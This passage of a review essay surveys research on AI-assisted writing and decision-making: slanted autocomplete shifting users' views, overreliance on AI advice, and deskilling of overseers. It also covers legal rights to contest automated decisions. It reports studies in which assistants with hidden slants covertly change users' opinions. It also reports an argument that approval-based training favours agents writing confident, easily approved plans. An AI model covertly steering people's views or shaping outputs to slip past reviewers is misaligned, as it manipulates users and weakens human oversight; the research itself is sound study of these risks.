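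Participants also asked how the person in distress would feel. Several said they would value a reply less if they knew AI had helped write it, and one called it "a violation of trust". They expected that if such tools became common, people would start to doubt replies written without AI. A visible record could protect people who write without AI, but it would also expose everyone who had used it, so volunteers might not want to share the record.

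### Whether the assistant's views become the writer's

The parent who writes to the school board could type every word and still take the argument from the assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, the paper that started this line of research, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. In one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media was good for society, and in the other, that it was bad.

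People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone, according to 500 independent judges who rated their sentences. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, because people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the slant still affected those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

The assistant also affected people's answers in a survey after the task. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants had small effects, moving average answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

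Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong. They didn't ask about people's opinions before the task or test whether a warning would help. A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, which included Jakesch, addressed both omissions in experiments published in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments.

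In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Using the assistant moved people's views towards favouring testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the list did, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the other users. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, which should make a shift towards the AI harder to find in this group. If the result holds, a provenance record that marked only accepted text would miss the AI's influence on these writers, because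 it would show nothing from the AI in their essays.

The second experiment tested visibility directly. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and had them write about one of these topics weeks later. Some wrote with a slanted AI assistant. Of these, some were explicitly warned about its bias before they started, and others were told immediately afterwards. People with the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Neither the warning nor the later explanation reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

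This is strong evidence against relying on a general notice, but weaker evidence against showing the slant of each suggestion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to the disclaimers that chatbots already carry, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A writer who sees a warning at the start has to remember it and apply it to every sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need to see something beside the biased suggestion when it appears. Hossain and colleagues' permission prompts support that idea, since unsafe approvals fell when people saw specific facts beside the decision. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from the warning, because its 1,097 participants were split among several groups.

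It is unclear why the shift happens. People may adjust their stated view to fit what they have just written, or they may infer their view from it. The suggestions may also make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. If so, showing the other side's arguments should help. If people instead infer their views from what they write, writing down their own position before seeing any suggestions would matter more. Science News reports that Naaman does this himself so that he knows "the seed [of the idea] is mine".

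The option to edit may even hide the AI's influence. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) combined 19 interviews with an analysis of 1,291 co-writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions had become central to writing and had displaced some of the work of finding ideas and words. Writers didn't notice the AI's influence and felt in full control, because in principle they could always change the final text. The parent can delete any sentence, but that doesn't bring back the argument they might have made without the assistant's suggestions.

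People may also knowingly accept text that misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. More than 11,000 readers then judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. With AI, writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers used the data to reduce the distortions, people accepted the resulting text less often.

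Visibility did not change these writers' choice, but it made the choice an informed one. Someone who knows that a paragraph makes them sound more certain than they are, and uses it anyway, has made an author's decision, much like a politician who approves a bold speech. Readers may still be misled, and writers gain from that. In a further test of 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more. If readers reward hidden help and, as PeerPen's users expected, penalise visible help, writers have little reason to show the AI's part voluntarily.

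### What each feature protects

The best evidence is for comments tied to passages, and it covers both the feeling of authorship and the production of the text. It comes from a study of 22 students working on other people's essays, which didn't separate the effect of the comments' position from the effect of their length. The study also didn't measure whether the comments changed the students' views.

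Interviews suggest that writing first helps people feel that the text is theirs. It probably also leads them to write more of the text themselves, since they start with their own words. Most interestingly, it may help them keep their own views, because a draft written before the assistant appears would record what they thought before its help. The warning experiment didn't test whether writing first has this effect.

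Marking the AI's text is the best way to establish who produced which words, provided the marks stay after the writer accepts the text. HaLLMark's users also reported a stronger feeling of ownership. Marking doesn't protect people's views, though, because a suggestion can influence even someone who rejects it. To do that, a mark would have to show which position a suggestion supports, and perhaps offer the opposing argument beside it. For the parent, the grey text might be labelled "argues for testing".

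One experiment could test both writing first and such labels. Researchers would ask people for their opinions weeks in advance, then give everyone a slanted assistant. Half would have to write a short draft before the assistant appeared. Within each half, some people would see a label on every suggestion and others would see no labels. The researchers would record ownership ratings, the source of every sentence, and people's opinions immediately afterwards and a month later.

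The experiment would have to be large. If the assistant shifts opinions by 0.2 standard deviations and a label halves that shift, the difference to detect is only 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the experiment would need about 1,570 people with labels and 1,570 without. If participants' earlier answers accounted for half of the variation in their later ones, about 800 people in each group would be enough.

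People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so a change of opinion would not by itself show that someone had lost authorship of their views. The researchers could show participants their old and new answers side by side and ask whether they stood by the change and why. If the parent still supported standardised tests and could defend the argument without the assistant, the view would be theirs even if the assistant had suggested it.

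## Does it keep people's judgement independent?

Nobody can mark the parent's opinion of standardised tests right or wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant weakened the parent's judgement. Many other questions have right answers, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a court accepted a piece of evidence. On questions like these, researchers can measure independent judgement by whether people reject wrong advice, accept right advice, and can still do the task later without the system. Rejecting all advice doesn't count as independent judgement, because it takes no more judgement than accepting all of it.

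### Measuring reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. The most informative designs record a person's own first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Researchers can then calculate two shares:

relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

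relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications alone and then sees a model's advice on each.

| Officer's first answer | Model's advice | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

If she always follows the model, she gets 80 right. Her relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is zero. A colleague with the same first answers keeps 7 of the 14 correct answers that the model would have changed to wrong ones and accepts 18 of its 24 corrections, so he gets 81 right. Their accuracy is almost the same, although she has stopped using her own judgement. Yet accuracy was the most commonly reported measure, appearing in 16 of the 22 experiments.

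Trust ratings are even less informative. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust a system they have to use anyway. Neither rating shows whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Confidence has the same weakness. In the Magentic-UI study, people felt equally sure about accepting right and wrong answers.

The experiments may also make people look more independent than they are. In 20 of the 22, people answered before they saw the advice, because calculating the two shares requires a first answer. Most products show the advice immediately, and answering first is itself a way to reduce overreliance. Twenty of the experiments used people without relevant expertise. Few researchers have measured whether people lose skills or rely on a system differently as they get used to it.

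### Explanations and the cost of checking

When an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, its explanations could improve their decisions simply by persuading them to follow it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI had this advantage in early experiments where explanations improved people's decisions. In one, which asked people to identify fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 51% of the reviews correctly, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. These experiments may not support designers' early hope that people would notice bad advice from the bad reasons given for it.

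Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the answer.

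On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. The explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Better explanations written by a person didn't reliably improve accuracy either.

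The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, which may have taught them to rely on it less.

Checking an AI's explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that this was why explanations had failed to reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as Horvitz's assistant weighed the drawbacks of asking a question. For example, if an AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake wastes two minutes, a check is worth up to 24 seconds.

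A study of 340 people tested the idea with mazes. An AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. In the smaller ones, people followed wrong advice about equally often whether or not they saw the route.

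In further studies, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easy to follow, such as a highlighted route rather than a list of directions ("left, up, right"). It also fell when correct answers paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, which designers can influence by making checking easier. Their mazes were an unusually favourable case, however, because every wrong explanation contained a visible fault. An agent could give sensible reasons for choosing Saturday and still overlook the football match.

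Later work mostly agrees. Raees and Papangelis list two common types of explanation, showing similar examples and showing which features mattered, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect either. Each of these findings rests on no more than three experiments. Links to sources look more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and others (not the PeerPen team) in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong answers alike, while clickable sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People can compare an answer with its source, whereas an explanation may only repeat the AI's mistake in more detail.

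### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think about the advice instead of making it easier to check. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements with an explanation, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient. The researchers compared two ordinary designs, which showed the advice immediately, with three designs meant to force some thought:

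- People answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| Result | Advice shown immediately | Three forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

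The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI to mislead them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also made less use of good advice. Judging by the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right. By the definition of independent judgement, the designs made people better at rejecting wrong advice but somewhat worse at accepting right advice.

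The researchers found no reliable difference between the three forcing designs. A delay or a button may work just as well as answering first, which the experiment is often cited to support.

Its other well-known finding, that people dislike being made to think, should also be treated with caution. People rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex, but on average they wanted to use them often only slightly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance. There was a clearer correlation between how much people liked and trusted a design and how badly they did when the advice was wrong.

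The 2026 review lists forcing designs among the methods that work, but that entry cites the same experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. The review also cites newer work by de Jong and others (2025), who propose partial explanations to make people think and so reduce overreliance.

### A summary before or after the source

Shopping sites and search engines usually put an AI summary above the material it summarises, rather than asking people to answer first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's opinions of products on Amazon. Each of 278 people considered a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, as if buying them for a friend. For each product, they read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. After each stage, they rated the product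 and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and assigned the order at random. They also made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgements ("easy to set up" became "hard to set up"), so that the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews. They measured influence as

influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × direction of the source

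where the direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one.

The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The researchers' estimates imply that a negative summary shown before the reviews lowered opinions by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3.

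When the summary disagreed with the reviews, people's judgements moved further towards the reviews. But this correction works only if people go on to read the reviews, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary clicked on fewer of the links below it.

People also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. A warning to be sceptical of AI may do little for people who already think they are ignoring it.

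The products had no correct ratings, so the experiment measured influence, not overreliance. A genuine summary of thousands of reviews could deserve more weight than four individual reviews, but giving the same summary more than twice as much weight when it appears first is harder to justify. But the researchers measured each change in rating immediately after the source appeared, and their main test of order did not compare final ratings, so the advantage of coming first may shrink once people have read everything.

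Designers can easily move a summary below a few reviews. This lets people form a first impression from the reviews themselves without having to write an answer. The museum agent could likewise show the available days and sellers before it recommends one.

### Links from each reading to its source

Reading the source first is less practical when the source is a 14-page court judgment. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. The tool shows a case as a summary, a timeline, a graph of the court's reasoning and a table of evidence. The table separates what each item was meant to prove from whether the court accepted it, why, and how it affected the ruling. An icon beside each entry opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph and highlights the passage, leaving the surrounding text visible.

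Sixteen people each read one judgment as an ordinary PDF and another in JudgmentLens, then answered five questions about each judgment. Both judgments were about thefts, and the researchers varied the order and which judgment went with which tool.

| Average result | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| People's rating of their own understanding (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
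| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

The first three differences are statistically reliable, but the difference in scores is not. People felt they understood much more, but there is only weak evidence that they did.

JudgmentLens makes checking easy, which should lead people to rely on the AI less when it is wrong. The study couldn't test this, because the researchers had checked the facts and linked passages in advance and planted no errors, so participants had no wrong advice to reject. The researchers measured only perceived control, which participants rated at 6.19 out of 7 with JudgmentLens, 2.50 with the PDF and 5.06 with the PDF plus the DeepSeek chatbot. The chatbot session always came last and used a different case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the control ratings don't show whether people can detect errors.

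Ratings for how easily people could verify what they read followed a different order. The plain PDF scored highest at 5.50, ahead of JudgmentLens at 4.63 and the chatbot at 3.63. People can feel most in control with a tool even when they find its content harder to verify.

The interviews suggest that an interface can also support independent thought by listing the evidence in a table, where readers can notice items they would never have asked about. With the chatbot, people had to know what to ask. One said that without having read a similar case as a PDF, "I would have been like a headless fly." The tool still determines which items the table includes, though, so a reader who never opens the judgment can't notice what it omits.

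### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Open-ended writing often has no wrong answer to reject, so Welzel and Vincent measured how closely people's text resembled the AI's. They asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a full answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative task.

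One of their four measures was word overlap:

overlap = different words that appear in both texts / different words that appear in either text

The researchers also compared the AI text with texts by people who had seen no suggestion, because any two answers about one story will share some words. In the analytical task, overlap averaged 0.104 without the suggestion and 0.128 with it. The match in sentiment roughly doubled, from 0.070 to 0.147, but similarity in meaning did not rise reliably. In the creative task, only the match in sentiment rose reliably. An outline may leave people freer than a finished answer, but the comparison can't establish that because the two kinds of help came with different tasks.

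Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that makes this influence visible. Writers save the AI text they have consulted, and bars beside their draft show in real time how closely the draft resembles it. Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One worked to lower the bars. Another saw a low reading and concluded, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

A study of four students can show only that such reactions occur. The second reaction is a useful warning that a meter with no target can encourage borrowing as easily as restraint. The bars can also miss an argument that the writer has rephrased, as can Zhang and colleagues' log of accepted text. The editor may help people notice what they have copied, which is also relevant to psychological ownership. But neither study tested whether people could recognise bad advice. The researchers had checked the suggestions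 in the main experiment and included no misleading ones.

### Whether the ability to oversee wears away

All of these experiments measured people during a single task or session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the larger danger builds up over time. To oversee an agent, a person needs to know the work, stay alert and keep track of what the agent is doing. People keep up these abilities by doing the work themselves, so they get less practice as an agent takes over more of it. This leaves them least prepared when a rare failure makes their oversight essential. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

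They also argue that approvals can create a feedback loop that older automation did not have. Developers can use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. Tired or deskilled people approve plans because the plans read well, and the developer counts those approvals as successes. Even if nobody intends it, training then favours agents that write confident, simple plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

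Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links sustained AI use to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. They also cite evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and reports from developers who feel distant from the code they review. They collected no new data, and they don't estimate how much ability people lose or how fast. The connectivity evidence is indirect, because weaker connectivity doesn't show that someone has become worse at writing or catching errors.

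The argument also combines problems that need different remedies. When Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, they had probably become tired or careless, and a break might have restored their attention. A break doesn't help someone who has lost the necessary knowledge, or a beginner who never acquired it because an agent always did the work.

Working with AI can teach people as well as deskill them, at least when they get feedback on their mistakes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more silent defects after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. Raees and Papangelis cite a 2025 paper by Buçinca and others, which reports that explanations designed around people's likely misconceptions can improve those people's own decision-making skills. Ordinary agents seldom provide feedback on mistakes. The parent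 learns about the football match by accident, and a loan officer may never learn that a refused applicant would have repaid.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the work without AI, record their own view before seeing the agent's, and rotate between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. This would measure how well people reject wrong advice over months of normal work. As they acknowledge, such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge performance.

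### When letting a skill go is a fair trade

People often give up skills without regretting it. Pattie Maes did not want to repair her own car engine, however good the tools, and the parent loses little by forgetting how to compare ticket sellers. Practice takes time that people could spend on something they care about or do better than a machine. The system may also be better at oversight than people are. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so a decline in the human skill would have reduced protection only slightly in that case.

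Whether it is worth practicing a skill depends on how often people will need it and what happens if they lack it. Suppose staying in practice takes an hour a month, or twelve hours a year, and the system fails once every five years. If people without the skill would lose 20 hours to each failure, the expected loss is four hours a year, and practice isn't worth the time. If they would lose 1,000 hours, the expected loss is 200 hours a year, and practice is worth it.

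Mitchell and colleagues reject the related objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. A user who can't evaluate an action is still responsible for it. They also reject the claim that better-aligned systems will soon make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such systems and current safety rules rely on human overseers.

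The case for letting a skill lapse is strongest when the person who saves the effort also bears the risk, as the parent does. If a loan officer can no longer assess an application unaided, the bank saves time but the applicants suffer from the mistakes. People who appeal face the same problem if the reviewer can only follow the model's reasoning and so can't offer an independent opinion.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to follow people for months and then test them without AI. For example, they could randomly assign trainee loan officers to work without AI, with AI advice shown immediately, with AI advice shown after they give their own answer, or with AI on four days out of five. Each month, they would plant some wrong advice and record how often people rejected it and how often they accepted correct advice. At the end, everyone would assess new applications alone. The group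 without AI is needed because trainees improve with experience, and using AI could slow that improvement without making their judgement worse than when they started.

Afterwards, the researchers should let everyone practise without AI and measure how quickly they catch up. If officers do worse alone but still catch the planted errors, they have lost a skill they didn't need for oversight. If they miss more errors each month but recover after a few days of practice, regular days without AI would be a simple remedy. If they miss more and don't recover, the AI system is weakening the human check that the bank relies on.

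## Do legal rights to challenge change decisions?

If the loan officer who should check the model no longer notices its mistakes, the applicant with the outdated income figure has to point out the error herself. Legislators in Europe and some US states have given people in her position rights to information and review. Most people never use these rights, so their effect on decisions is harder to establish.

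### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a decision about a person is based "solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

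A company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Because Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a bank can take its refusals outside it by having an employee look at them first. European data protection authorities have therefore said that the employee's involvement must be meaningful and not "a token review". The conscientious loan officer who confirms the refusal because the score fits the outdated file is a hard case, since she has looked at the file but added nothing to what the model already used. Draft guidance from the Dutch authority, described in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026),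 would require reviewers to have real power to overrule the system and to use that power when warranted.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023. The German credit bureau SCHUFA calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bureau had made no decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

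Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned what an applicant may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the company responsible for the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

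This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, though it doesn't give anyone a right to run the model. The loan applicant could learn that her recorded income was decisive, and would then know to look for a payslip.

Article 22 gives her a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that made the decision. She has to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for an independent review, which can take a long time, as the Uber case shows.

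### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros for making fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and telling them too little about it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers couldn't earn money from the platform while they were blocked. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, these blocks broke the rule because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore doesn't settle how much human review is enough, such as whether it would be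 sufficient for staff to look at each block for five seconds.

Uber disputes the facts, telling Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that it never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, held that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. On that view, a chance to object afterwards does not make up for an unlawful automated block.

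Uber has stopped the practice, which helps every later driver, including those who would never have complained. The 171 drivers in France who did complain have gained less. Their complaint reached CNIL in 2020, and the decision came in August 2026. The fine does not compensate them, so a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action. The Dutch authority has not published how many drivers the system blocked, or how many it blocked by mistake.

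Companies may also never pay the fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced so far.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The rewritten article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could claim that a contract made automation necessary even if a person could have taken the same decision.

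At present, the loan applicant can argue that the bank didn't need to automate her refusal because a loan officer could have made the decision. Under that clause of the Commission's text, this argument would fail, although she would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Her protection would depend less on limits to automated decisions and more on her right to object afterwards. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

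Member states' governments have since revised the proposal in the Council. An early draft appeared to drop the new structure, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the wording that people have "the right not to be subject to" such decisions. But its contract exception still let a company automate a decision that a human could also make, so the applicant's argument about loan officers would have failed under this draft too.

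Article 22 still applies in its original form in December 2026 because the EU institutions have not yet agreed on the Digital Omnibus. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A draft from two Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). On 19 November the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which had brought the Uber drivers' complaint, joined a coalition urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

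Since 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom has allowed companies to make significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records, according to Rijo.

### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, and it covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies to decisions that a person made with the help of a high-risk AI system, for instance in hiring or credit scoring. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The conscientious loan officer's refusal could fall under this article even if her review takes it outside Article 22. But Article 86 gives no right to have the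 decision reconsidered.

The Council adopted changes to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The compromise text delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports. Digital Policy Alert reports that the deal also set fixed dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system on them.

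Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system. A person who invoked it today could expect a dispute over whether it applies yet. Even if it does, people may not know to ask for an explanation until the duty to inform them takes effect.

The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, sets out a fuller procedure than either of these laws. When a platform removes a post or restricts an account, it must send the user a statement explaining the facts, the law or platform rule behind the decision, whether it used automated means, and how to appeal. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so software alone can't reject them. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaints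 duty.

A user who loses can go to a certified dispute body outside the company. This body comes closest to the independent reviewer Abiri and others want, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Companies must tell people before they use such technology and explain on request how it worked in their case. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions.

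A company need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The rules also define human involvement in more detail than Article 22 does. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision. An officer who confirmed a score without looking at anything else would not meet that test. SB 947, a 2026 California measure, is narrower and deals with automated discipline and dismissal at work, the kind of decision the Uber drivers faced.

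Colorado shows why it is risky to cite a statute without checking whether it is in force. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have given people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2026, a refused applicant in Colorado therefore cannot invoke either law.

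### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

Figures on appeals are available for health insurance and content moderation, where insurers and platforms have to report them. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, has compiled the 2023 insurance figures for plans sold on the federal marketplace (HealthCare.gov) and for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people. The platform figures come from the European Commission's reporting on the Digital Services Act.

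| Decision | How many people challenged | How many decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Denied claims, HealthCare.gov plans, 2023 | Fewer than 1% | 44% of appeals |
| Refused requests for advance approval, Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% of appeals, fully or partly |
| Content restrictions in the EU, appeals to the platform | About 165 million appeals | About 30% of appeals |
| Content restrictions in the EU, outside dispute bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |

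None of these figures separates decisions that software made alone from those in which a person took part, so they are evidence about appeals in general. Platforms restrict content billions of times a year in the EU, so the 165 million appeals to platforms cover a few per cent of restrictions at most.

The rights clearly change some decisions. Tens of millions of posts and accounts were restored, as were several hundred thousand medical approvals. These numbers should encourage an applicant who is deciding whether to appeal.

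They are much less informative about the decisions that nobody challenged. Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Suppose that every reversal corrected a mistake and every rejected appeal was rightly rejected. Then

share of refusals that were wrong = (share challenged × share reversed) + (share unchallenged × error rate among them)

Of all refusals, 11.7% were challenged, and 81.7% of those challenges succeeded, so 9.6% of all refusals are known to have been wrong. Nobody knows the error rate among the 88.3% that went unchallenged. If 5% of those were wrong, the overall error rate would be 14%. If they were wrong as often as the challenged ones, it would be about 82%. The 81.7% success rate therefore doesn't show whether the insurer is usually right or usually wrong.

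The success rate of appeals can't show how many unchallenged refusals were wrong, because people don't appeal at random. A patient with a determined doctor and good records is more likely to appeal and more likely to win, so the unchallenged refusals may contain fewer mistakes. But many people with equally strong cases never appeal, some because they don't know they can. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five people did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

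A reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was a mistake. An insurer may have refused coverage because a document was missing, then approved it once the doctor sent the document. A low success rate for appeals doesn't by itself show that the original decisions were sound, since it could result from careful first decisions or from reviewers who defer to them.

Rare appeals also weaken the pressure on an institution to avoid mistakes. If patients challenge one refusal in nine and win four times in five, the insurer has to reverse only about a tenth of its refusals. At that rate, it can make many mistakes without having to correct them. For the marketplace plans, appeals changed the outcome of fewer than one in 200 denied claims.

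### Whether people feel fairly treated

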